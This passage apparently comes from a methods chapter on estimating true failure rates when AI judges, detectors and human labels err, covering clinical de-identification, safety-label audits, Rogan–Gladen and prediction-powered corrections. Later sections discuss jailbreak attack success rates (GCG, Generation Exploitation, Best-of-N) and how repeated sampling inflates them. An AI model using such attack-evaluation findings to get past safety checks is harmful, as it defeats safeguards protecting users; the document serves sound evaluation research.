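The judge can be badly wrong about how much damage a tool does. Among 552 MIMIC-III passages de-identified by Llama, human labellers found 10 with a relevant change. The judge flagged 72, and only 8 of those were correct, so its estimate of the damage rate would be 13% when the true rate was 1.8%. On 405 passages from the letters, processed by ClinicalBERT with Presidio, it underestimated the damage, at 4.0% when the true rate was 6.4%. A comparison of tools based on this judge could easily be wrong.

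A more direct method is to decide beforehand what the tool must leave unchanged. Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus*, tested a de-identification tool for Greek on 500 artificial discharge notes. They marked the identifiers and also listed 6,747 pieces of clinical content, such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory values, then checked whether the tool had preserved each one exactly. They argue that recall means little without such a check, because a tool that deletes the whole document has a recall of 100%.

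The tool removed 96.6% of identifiers and altered 190 of the 6,747 clinical items, or 2.8%. The alteration rate varied widely between types of content.

| Clinical content | Items | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 993 | 1 (0.1%) |
| Procedures | 737 | 5 (0.7%) |
| Laboratory values | 953 | 16 (1.7%) |
| Drug names | 1,849 | 108 (5.8%) |
| Terms named after people | 177 | 35 (19.8%) |

Drug names and terms named after people look like proper names and together account for three quarters of the damage. The drug figures are derived from the published totals. A test with more of these terms would have given a much higher overall rate from the same tool. The rate on real notes could also differ, since a language model wrote the test notes and the researchers had built the tool they were testing.

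The tool replaces identifiers with invented ones, which makes its false positives hard to spot. If it mistook "Wilson" in "Wilson's disease" for a patient's name, the note might describe "Harris's disease", which doesn't exist. A tag such as "[NAME]" would at least show the reader that something was missing.

Rorris and colleagues also sorted the misses by what they revealed. At least part of an identifier survived in 210 of the 500 notes (42%). Most of the leftovers were pieces of the hospital's own name or address, and many others were vague dates such as a month and year. Only three notes (0.6%) contained a complete identifier linked to a patient. Two of them included a relative's phone number, and the third included a companion's surname.

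## When the reference labels miss identifiers

Recall and precision both depend on reference labels, and the people who write those labels also miss identifiers. The MIT group had a program search for identifiers that its clinicians had missed, but many studies have no such check. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) found that some apparent false positives were real identifiers that the labellers had missed, and that correcting the labels changed which detector looked best.

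They used 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in these notes, of which about 72% were dates and 22% were names. The last column of the table is recall divided by precision, times 100.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Items removed per 100 labelled identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 57.4% | 96.4% | 60 |
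| General name recognition plus patterns | 77.3% | 34.4% | 225 |
| OpenMed PII | 80.1% | 69.4% | 115 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% | 109 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% | 141 |

Pattern matching rarely removed text it should have kept, but it missed more than two in five identifiers. Adding a general name recogniser helped find many more, but also produced 7,832 false positives because the recogniser mistook drugs, diagnoses and anatomy for names. OpenMed PII, a model trained to find personal information, did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest F1 of the eight language models in the study. DeepSeek V3.2 missed fewer identifiers than Claude but had more than three times as many false positives.

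### Identifiers that only insiders recognise

Staff at Texas Children's Hospital abbreviate its name to "TCH" in their notes, which also contain clinic codes, pager numbers and the names of buildings such as Mark Wallace Tower. A model given only HIPAA's 18 identifier categories could easily miss "TCH" because it looks like any other medical abbreviation.

HIPAA's list doesn't mention hospital abbreviations, but Palacios and colleagues argue that its catch-all last category covers them. A specialist clinic, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date could together single out one child. They cite a study that matched 35 of 81 patients named in news reports to their Washington State hospital records, even though the records contained no names or addresses.

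How much a hospital's initials, such as "TCH", reveal depends on what the reader already knows. If a hospital releases notes under its own name, removing its initials hides very little, but a clinic code might still narrow the search to a few patients.

### Steering a model by instruction

The basic prompt listed HIPAA's categories with examples. In one run with this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 identifiers. Of these, 61 were the insider kind: 38 institution abbreviations, 15 building or facility names, and 8 department or clinic codes.

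The researchers then added four local categories to the prompt: staff names next to credentials, pager and internal phone numbers, names and abbreviations of institutions, and names of buildings. This recovered 48 of the 61 misses, but the model also removed more clinical text. Another version of the prompt kept the local categories and added examples of what to leave alone, such as clock times, laboratory results, drug doses and words for relatives. It still told the model to remove anything ambiguous that could identify a person.

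The table shows averages over five runs. The counts, and the F1 in the middle row, follow from the published recall and precision.

| Prompt | Recall | Precision | F1 | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 95.8% | 88.1% | 0.918 | 224 | 690 |
| With local categories | 97.5% | 80.7% | 0.883 | 133 | 1,240 |
| With local categories and exceptions | 96.9% | 82.9% | 0.893 | 165 | 1,060 |

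Naming the local categories in the prompt prevented about 90 misses but added about 550 false positives. Adding the exceptions then removed about 180 false positives but brought back about 30 misses. The basic prompt had the highest F1.

The same instructions had very different effects on other models. gpt-oss-120b's precision rose from 20% to 92% between the basic prompt and the final one. Adding the local categories cut MiniMax M2.5's recall by 14 points. A prompt tuned on one model therefore needs to be tested again on any other model.

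Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements in which models reviewed their own or each other's work or voted on what to remove, but none had a better average F1 than a single pass with the final prompt.

### False positives that were real identifiers

While comparing those arrangements, the researchers noticed that the models kept removing local terms the annotators had not marked. They found 414 such terms across the 100 notes, all of which had counted as false positives. The annotators had been trained on local identifiers but still missed operating-room codes, abbreviations such as "TCH" and names such as "West Campus".

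The researchers picked the ten notes where models and labels disagreed most and had an expert judge 49 of the disputed instances in context. The expert ruled that all 49 were real identifiers. This is good evidence that the labels had gaps, but it is weaker than 49 independent confirmations because the instances covered only 22 different terms and the paper credits one of its authors with the adjudication. Most of the 414 items received no expert review.

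The researchers then marked every occurrence of the 22 terms in the ten notes. This added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531, for a total of 1,758. The basic prompt's recall on these notes was 0.972 with the old labels and 0.847 with the corrected ones.

These figures imply that the basic prompt caught about 1,488 identifiers by the old labels and 1,489 by the new ones, so it found almost none of the 227. The prompt with exceptions caught 222 of them. If those 222 had still counted as false positives, its precision on the ten notes would have been about 74% instead of 84%.

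The ranking by F1 also reversed. On the corrected notes, the prompt with exceptions scored 0.907 and the one with only local categories scored 0.887. The basic prompt had a recall of 84.7%, so it would need a precision of nearly 98% to match 0.907. Its precision on the full set was 88%.

### Why a shared blind spot looks like accuracy

If the labellers overlook an identifier, the scoring program counts no miss for a detector that also overlooks it, and counts a false positive for a detector that finds it. Suppose a set of notes contains 1,000 identifiers, and the labellers mark 900 but overlook 100 clinic codes. Two detectors each remove 880 of the marked identifiers and 60 harmless words. Detector A removes none of the clinic codes, and detector B removes all of them.

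| | Recall by the labels | Precision by the labels | True recall | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 97.8% | 93.6% | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| Detector B | 97.8% | 84.6% | 98.0% | 94.2% |

Detector B is better on both true measures, but anyone comparing the two by the labels would choose detector A.

Medical researchers have studied this problem in tests for disease. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test catches only half of the people who are ill. A new test with a true recall of 80% still appears to have a recall of 80% if its misses are unrelated to the reference test's, but it appears to have a recall of 96% if the two tests tend to miss the same patients (a correlation of 0.4).

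A dental example suggests that the gap can be even larger in practice. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews software that looks for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. One commercial product had a recall of 92.3% when measured against people's readings of the same images, and 47.9% when measured against three-dimensional scans. Many of these lesions don't show on ordinary dental X-rays, so people and software reading the same image are likely to miss the same ones. The two evaluations may also have differed in other ways.

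In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, imperfect reference labels strongly biased the estimated difference in recall or specificity between two tests only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other's errors were unrelated to them. The Houston prompts come close to that case, because the basic prompt had nearly the same blind spot as the annotators and the local prompts did not.

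### How far the correction can be trusted

The ten notes are not typical, because the researchers chose them for having the most disagreement. But the reversal would hold even if the reference labels for the other 90 notes had no gaps. With only the 227 identifiers missing from the labels, the basic prompt's recall on all 100 notes would fall to about 92% and its F1 to about 0.90, compared with an F1 of about 0.91 for the prompt with exceptions. This small margin would probably grow if the other notes had similar gaps.

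The reversal depends on the expert's rulings. Someone who thinks an operating-room code identifies nobody could reasonably keep the old labels for those codes, and the basic prompt would then compare somewhat better.

The corrected labels may also make the models look better than they are. The models supplied the candidates for the expert to review, so the expert never saw an identifier that both the annotators and the models had missed. Rechecking only the cases where a test and its reference disagree is known in medicine as discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that statisticians typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. The final prompt's recall of 0.981 on the corrected notes is therefore probably too high. Its precision may be too low, because an informal look at the roughly 320 remaining false positives suggested that many were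 unmarked dates.

The researchers also wrote the local instructions after studying errors in these same notes, so recovering 48 of 61 misses is an optimistic estimate for new notes. Their only other test used 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, and most of the identifiers in those notes were ordinary. The best language model had an F1 of 0.894 on them with the basic prompt. TiDE, an older system from Stanford, had an F1 of 0.866 but the highest recall. The language models' large advantage in the cancer notes may not carry over to hospitals whose notes contain less local shorthand.

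### Safety labels from non-specialists

People who label chatbot answers can also miss harm. If the labeller and the judge both fail to recognise a fatal dose and mark the answer harmless, the judge's verdict will be scored as correct. If a detector flagged the answer after checking the dose against a drug database, that would count as a false positive. This is less of a problem for jailbreak labels that count any compliance as harmful, because a careful reader can usually recognise compliance without expert knowledge.

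*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* reports how often two clinicians changed existing safety labels. They reviewed 794 messages from the suicide and self-harm part of Aegis 2.0, a publicly available safety dataset from NVIDIA, and changed 55 of the labels (6.9%), 26 from safe to unsafe and 29 from unsafe to safe.

The number of unsafe messages changed by only three, so a failure rate based on the labels would barely change. A detector's score would change more, since one that reproduced the original labels perfectly would have a recall and a specificity of only about 93% by the clinicians' labels. Some of the changes may reflect a different definition, because the clinicians were looking specifically for mental-health crises. One of the two clinicians also worked for Verily, whose competing filter the study was testing.

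The 6.9% can't be applied to other subjects, because warning signs of suicide are fairly familiar to the public and non-specialists might do much worse on drug interactions. Relabelling by a model is not a substitute for expert review. *Protect* (2025) describes relabelling public safety datasets with a model because many of the original labels came from keywords and ignored context. A model may correct such mistakes well but still make some of the same other errors as the detectors that developers later score against its labels.

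Expert review of labels in one subject is weak evidence for the labels in another. *ExpGuard* (2026) has 2,275 test items on finance, medicine and law, which a group of language models labelled. Financial experts agreed closely with the models' labels (a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses), and *ExpGuard* treats this as support for the medical and legal labels too. But no doctor or lawyer checked those, and models that label financial items accurately could still miss a dangerous drug combination.

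Models can help experts find mistakes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that where language models were most confident, their labels matched expert relabelling better than a dataset's original labels did. But sending experts only the cases that models dispute is risky. For *CRADLE Bench*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) had clinicians label 600 Reddit posts for crises such as suicidal thoughts and domestic violence. A psychologist then reviewed 131 posts on which the clinicians' labels differed from those of GPT and Claude models. The researchers don't report how many labels changed.

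They then tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same posts. Any label revised to match those models would have raised the models' scores, but experts did not review the mistakes that the models shared with the clinicians. Having experts also review a random sample of the undisputed cases would show how common these shared mistakes are.

Experts also disagree with each other. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked two oncologists to judge treatment recommendations for 50 invented lung-cancer patients, most of them chosen because AI systems had disagreed about them. The first oncologist matched the benchmark's labels on all 50 and the second on 34. They agreed on 19 of the 20 treatments the benchmark labelled unsupported, but on only one of the ten cases it labelled as lacking essential information. This was mainly because the first applied the benchmark's definitions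 strictly and the second accepted the genetic evidence as enough. A detector that gave the same answers as the first oncologist would score 100% against that oncologist's labels and 68% against the second's.

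## Estimating and reporting the true failure rate

A tester who knows a detector's error rates can estimate the true failure rate from the reported one. The algebra is easy, but it is much harder to get error rates that apply to the text in the test, and even good ones can leave the estimate very uncertain.

### Reversing the formula

The reported rate is a mixture of correct and mistaken flags, so solving that relation for the true rate gives

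true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the flags that the detector would raise if every response were harmless. The denominator, called Youden's J, is the factor by which an imperfect detector shrinks real differences, so dividing by it restores them.

In the clinical example, the detector reported a failure rate of 14%, and the correction gives

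(0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 5%

On everyday text, where the reported rate was 5.45% and the specificity 0.99, the formula also gives 5%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model judges.

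*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to convert the highest true failure rate a developer will accept into the corresponding reported rate. A limit of 5% becomes 14% on the clinical text and 5.45% on the everyday text. A reported rate of 10% would therefore be within the limit for the clinical text but nearly double the limit for the everyday text.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

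Recall and specificity come from a calibration set, a collection of texts that both people and the detector have labelled. Suppose clinicians have labelled 200 clinical texts as harmless and 100 as harmful, and the detector passes 180 of the harmless texts and flags 90 of the harmful ones. Chance affects the recall and specificity calculated from these counts, as well as the 14%, which comes from 1,000 responses.

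To combine the three uncertainties, write p for the reported rate, s for specificity, r for recall and θ for the true rate. Differentiating the formula shows how far the corrected rate moves when one input changes slightly: 1/J for the reported rate, (1 − θ)/J for specificity and −θ/J for recall. A share estimated from k texts has a variance of share × (1 − share) / k. Multiplying each variance by the square of its multiplier and adding the results gives

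variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / J²

where n is the number of test responses, m₀ the number of harmless calibration texts and m₁ the number of harmful ones.

| Input | Value | Texts | Shift in corrected rate per point of error | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 14% | 1,000 | 1.25 points | 23% |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 200 | 1.19 points | 77% |
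| Recall | 0.90 | 100 | 0.06 points | under 1% |

The standard error is 2.9 points, so the 95% interval is 5% ± 5.6 points, or 0% to 10.6%, since a failure rate can't be negative. Lee and colleagues use a slightly adjusted version that works better for small samples, which gives 0% to 10.2%. In their simulations, such intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost always missed it.

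Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, because even a small error in the false-positive rate affects every harmless response, and nearly all the responses are harmless. Collecting 10,000 test responses instead of 1,000 would narrow the margin only to ±5.0 points. Labelling 1,000 harmless calibration texts instead of 200 would narrow it to ±3.5. For a fixed budget of 300 labels, Lee and colleagues' allocation rule suggests labelling about six harmless texts for every harmful one, which would give a margin of ±5.1.

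It may be better to skip the detector and label a random sample by hand. If the clinicians instead labelled 300 responses drawn at random from the test and counted the harmful ones, the margin would be about ±2.5 points, less than half as wide. Lee and colleagues work out when each approach is more precise, assuming an unlimited supply of responses for the detector to score. With a recall and a specificity of 0.90, the corrected rate beats hand-labelling only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 5%, recall and specificity would both have to be about 0.96 for the corrected rate to beat hand-labelling. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough to do so.

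The correction is therefore most useful when the labels already exist, for example from an earlier test of similar text.

### Error rates from the wrong text

Suppose the tester has measured specificity only on everyday text and uses 0.99 to correct the clinical result. The "corrected" rate is

(0.14 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.89 = 14.6%

This is slightly worse than no correction, and it looks more reliable than the right answer. If the 0.99 were estimated from 200 harmless texts, the margin would be only ±2.9 points, and the interval of 11.7% to 17.5% would exclude the true rate of 5%.

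The opposite mistake, applying the clinical specificity of 0.90 to the everyday result, is easier to notice because it gives an impossible failure rate of −5.7%. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a paper on COVID-19 antibody surveys, proves that the expected reported rate must lie between the false-positive rate and the recall, which is the rule that exposed the mismatch in the MLCommons figures. But a result inside that range is weak evidence that the correction is right. The mistaken correction of the 14% passes this check because 14% lies between 1% and 90%.

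Averaging over different kinds of text can cause the same problem. Suppose half the responses in a test are everyday and half are clinical, and the model fails on 5% of each. The detector flags 9.7% of all responses. If nine tenths of the harmless calibration texts are everyday ones, the measured specificity is 0.981 and the corrected failure rate is 8.9%. Correcting the rate for each kind of text separately and then averaging gives the true rate of 5%.

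### Error rates known only roughly

If testers know the error rates only as ranges, they can calculate the corrected rate at the extremes. In the clinical example, a specificity between 0.88 and 0.92 and a recall between 0.80 and 0.95 put the true failure rate between 2.4% and 8.3%. Specificity accounts for most of this spread. Fixing recall at 0.90 narrows the range only to 2.6–7.3%, while fixing specificity at 0.90 narrows it to 4.7–5.7%.

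Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, build such ranges into the estimate. Their method uses a small set of responses with human labels and a large set labelled only by the detector. It finds the failure rate, recall and false-positive rate that make the observed counts most probable, while keeping the last two within ranges estimated from the human labels. This prevents a few unrepresentative labels from pushing the estimate towards implausible values.

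The method's gains over good existing methods are moderate. It reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 9%. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce.

Shen and colleagues also show that if testers fix the error rates at slightly wrong values, the resulting bias doesn't shrink as the test grows. When failures are rare, a mistake in the false-positive rate biases the estimate much more than an equal mistake in recall: 19 times as much at a true failure rate of 5%. Testers with few labels for ordinary harmless responses should therefore be especially cautious about correcting a low failure rate.

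### Multiplying by precision

Gao recommends a simpler correction for classifiers that flag too much, which is to multiply the reported rate by the detector's precision. This removes the false positives but leaves out every harmful response that the detector missed. Dividing by recall puts those back, which gives the same relation that showed the weakness of F1:

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

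The table compares two detectors on the same responses. The first has the precision and recall that Gao measured for the HarmBench classifier, and the second is hypothetical.

| | HarmBench classifier | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 40% | 12% |
| Precision | 0.835 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.974 | 0.30 |
| Reported rate × precision | 33.4% | 10.8% |
| Reported rate × precision / recall | 34.3% | 36.0% |

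Both results imply a true failure rate of about 35%. Multiplying by precision alone gives 10.8% for one of them, which would make the model look three times as safe.

In Gao's own data, 45% of the responses were harmful. The shortcut works well for the HarmBench classifier, lowering its reported rate from 53% to 44%. For the judge Phi-3.5-mini, it makes the estimate worse, lowering it from 36% to 29%, because that judge already had more false negatives than false positives. Gao acknowledges that a precision correction doesn't fix low recall.

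The same limitation affects the corrected ranking of attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because the researchers had no recall estimate to divide by. If the detector missed a larger share of real successes for Best-of-N than for other attacks, Best-of-N's fall from first place to last could also be wrong.

A classifier's precision on one test doesn't apply to another test with a different base rate. Gao's figures imply a specificity of about 0.84 for the HarmBench classifier. Suppose that specificity and the recall of 0.974 also held on a test where only 5% of responses were harmful. The classifier would flag 20% of responses, and only 24% of those flags would be right. Multiplying the 20% by the original precision of 0.835 and dividing by recall would put the true rate at about 17%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 5% because it uses specificity instead of precision.

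Evaluators should therefore estimate precision by having people read the flagged text from the test itself. Recall and specificity can be reused more safely, but only if the new text is similar to the text on which they were measured. The HarmBench classifier's error rates have varied widely between studies.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating recall and specificity. People label a random sample of the test's own responses, and the tester measures how far the detector's rate is from theirs in that sample. Subtracting the difference from the detector's rate on the remaining responses gives the estimate:

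estimate = detector's rate on the rest − (detector's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

Suppose the clinical test has 1,300 responses, and clinicians label 300 of them. In this sample, the detector flags 45 (15%) and the clinicians find 16 harmful (5.3%), so the detector's rate is 9.7 percentage points too high. The detector flags 14% of the other 1,000, so the estimated failure rate is 14% − 9.7%, or 4.3%.

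A refinement called PPI++ starts from the people's rate and gives the detector an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (detector's rate on the rest − detector's rate on the sample)

The estimator is plain PPI when λ is 1 and does not use the detector when λ is 0. The best value depends on how closely the detector's verdicts follow the human labels. Here it is about 0.24, which gives an estimate of 5.1%.

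The next table shows the expected margins of error for these sample sizes when the true rate is 5% and the detector's recall and specificity are both 0.90.

| Method, with 300 random labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.0 points |
| Plain PPI | ±4.0 points |
| People's labels alone | ±2.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.2 points |

Plain PPI is less precise here than ignoring the detector, because the detector's many false positives add noise. PPI++ gives the detector less weight and gets some benefit from it, equivalent to about 70 extra human labels.

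In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that for large samples plain PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen with any imperfect judge, and that PPI++ is at least as precise as either. They also tested the methods on people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. With labels for a tenth of the votes, fewer than 50 per pair of models, the 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen. The judges were poor, which widens Rogan–Gladen's intervals most because it divides by J.

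Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen because the labelled texts may come from a different source than the test responses, with a different base rate. Chen and colleagues assume the labelled texts are a random sample of the test responses and leave such differences to future work.

The earlier calibration set has 200 harmless and 100 harmful texts, so a third of it is harmful, compared with 5% of the test responses. Rogan–Gladen still recovers the 5% because it uses the detector's separate error rates on harmful and harmless texts. Plain PPI would give 10.7%, and PPI++ with its weight tuned on the calibration set would give about 20%. So PPI++ is the better choice when people can label a random sample of the test itself, and Rogan–Gladen is better when the labels come from similar text with a different share of harm. Neither method can correct the clinical result using labels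 from everyday text.

### One calibration set for several models

Testers can save a lot of labelling by measuring a judge's recall and specificity once and reusing them for every model, but the resulting comparison between models can be worse than one based on the raw rates.

In the earlier garak example, the detector reported a 26% failure rate for the average reference model and 42% for a new model with unusually worded refusals, although both actually failed 20% of the time. Correcting both rates with the reference models' recall and specificity gives 20% and 40%, so the false gap grows from 16 points to 20. The gap grows because the correction divides by J, which enlarges any error caused by differences between the new model's recall and specificity and those of the reference models. The error grows more when the judge is poor, because J is smaller.

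*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case from a test of how often models answered exam questions correctly. On biology, Google's Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
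|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| Raw judge | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the calibration set produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Using separate sets removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ estimated the direction correctly, but its interval did not contain the true difference.

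Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model, with intervals, before sharing calibration between models. A clear difference in J, as in biology, is a reason not to share, but finding no clear difference doesn't make sharing safe. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

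Checking whether one calibration works for all the models requires labels for each of them, so sharing it saves little labeling in a one-off comparison. It saves more if the same judge marks the same models again.

### When the detector reports zero

These corrections are of little use when a detector never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee company in Singapore. Its automatic quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects.

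When the reported rate is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is specificity minus one, which is zero or negative, so the corrected rate is never above zero, whatever the detector's recall. Multiplying by precision doesn't help either, because precision can't be measured when the detector flags nothing.

The zero came from how the developers had built the check. A conversation could fail only if the agent gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. In a later set, a judge noted possible bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the final verdict did not use these notes, so changing the judge's cut-off would have made no difference.

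Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding zero flags does not, by itself, limit the true rate. That is right if the detector's recall could be close to zero, as it was here. But a reported rate above 3% would probably have produced at least one flag in 100 conversations. If other evidence showed that recall was at least 0.20, the true rate would therefore probably be below about 15% (3% / 0.20).

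They also calculate that, with a recall of about 0.20, a reported rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate between 29% and 56%. They present this as a rough illustration, partly because they assumed a specificity between 0.95 and 1 instead of measuring it. With a specificity of 0.90, the same 10% could consist entirely of false positives.

What does help with a zero is for people to read a random sample of the responses that the detector passed. This also gives a direct way of estimating any failure rate:

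true rate = reported rate × precision + (1 − reported rate) × share of unflagged responses that are harmful

When the detector flags nothing, only the second part remains, which is an ordinary count by people. PPI++ is nearly the same calculation when the labels are a random sample of the whole test.

### When two rates can be compared

Even perfectly corrected rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). Correcting for detector error helps only with measurement validity.

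Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a study that compared two attacks on a Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89%, and GCG had 31%. But Generation Exploitation produced 392 responses to each request and was judged by the highest-scoring one, while GCG produced only one response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They liken this to comparing two-year survival with one medical treatment to three-year survival with another.

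They also sent a Llama 2 model each plain harmful request 50 times, with the randomness of its responses turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, though a different judge scored those responses. The jailbreak's apparent strength may therefore have come mostly from repetition.

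Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led DeepInception by 32 points, but it fell 50 points behind when the researchers limited both attacks to five responses per request. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

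The unit also affects the correction. If a test counts a request as a failure when any of 50 responses is flagged, the tester needs the detector's error rates for whole requests. In the earlier example, a detector with a specificity of 0.99 on single responses would flag 39.5% of requests to a model that never fails. If its recall is 0.90, correcting with the single-response figures raises the estimate to 43.3%. Using the whole-request specificity of 0.605 instead gives the true rate of zero. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking the whole procedure, including how it selects among the responses.

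The failure rate can also mislead when the test prompts don't ask for anything harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also reviewed ten prompts meant to elicit violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the rules, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Even if a detector correctly labelled every answer to such prompts as compliance, the failure rate would be a poor measure of safety.

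They recommend that testers define success precisely, state which requests the rate is meant to represent and what the attacker may do, and report the judge's performance separately for each model and attack.

### A model report

The invented report below covers the everyday test and the clinical test with the reported rate of 14%. It rounds the everyday test's 54.5 flags up to 55.

| | Everyday text | Clinical text |
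|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 55 (5.5%) | 140 (14.0%) |
| Flagged and truly harmful | 45 | 45 |
| Unflagged responses that people read | 200 of 945 | 200 of 860 |
| Harmful responses among those | 1 | 1 |
| **Corrected failure rate** | **5.0%** | **4.9%** |
| 95% interval | 4.6% to 7.1% | 4.6% to 6.9% |
| Precision | 82% | 32% |
| Recall, with 95% interval | 90% (63% to 98%) | 91% (66% to 98%) |

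The notes under the table would read:

- We counted single responses. Each prompt went to the model once, with no jailbreak and no system prompt.
- A response is harmful if following it could injure someone and it lacks a correction that would prevent the injury.
- The detector was version 2.1 of our classifier, which scored the request and the response together. It flagged scores of 0.50 or higher. We fixed this threshold before the test.
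- Two clinicians independently read all 195 flagged responses and 400 unflagged ones, without seeing the detector's verdicts. They agreed on 96% of them, and a third clinician settled the rest.
- We drew the unflagged responses at random, 200 from each field.
- The intervals reflect our choice of which unflagged responses to read. They do not cover errors by the clinicians or variation between prompts.

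The corrected clinical rate adds an estimate of the missed failures to the 45 confirmed ones. One harmful response in a sample of 200 unflagged responses suggests about four among all 860, for a total of about 49 failures in 1,000. The interval extends further upwards than downwards because the sample is also consistent with as many as 24 misses.

This interval is much narrower than the earlier 0% to 10.6%, mainly because the clinicians read every flag, which removed the uncertainty about false positives. The audit took 595 labels for the two fields. Recall remains uncertain because the sample contained only one miss per field, so any further labels would be most useful on unflagged responses. Chance variation between prompts adds roughly 1.4 points of uncertainty in each direction to a prediction about new prompts of the same kind.
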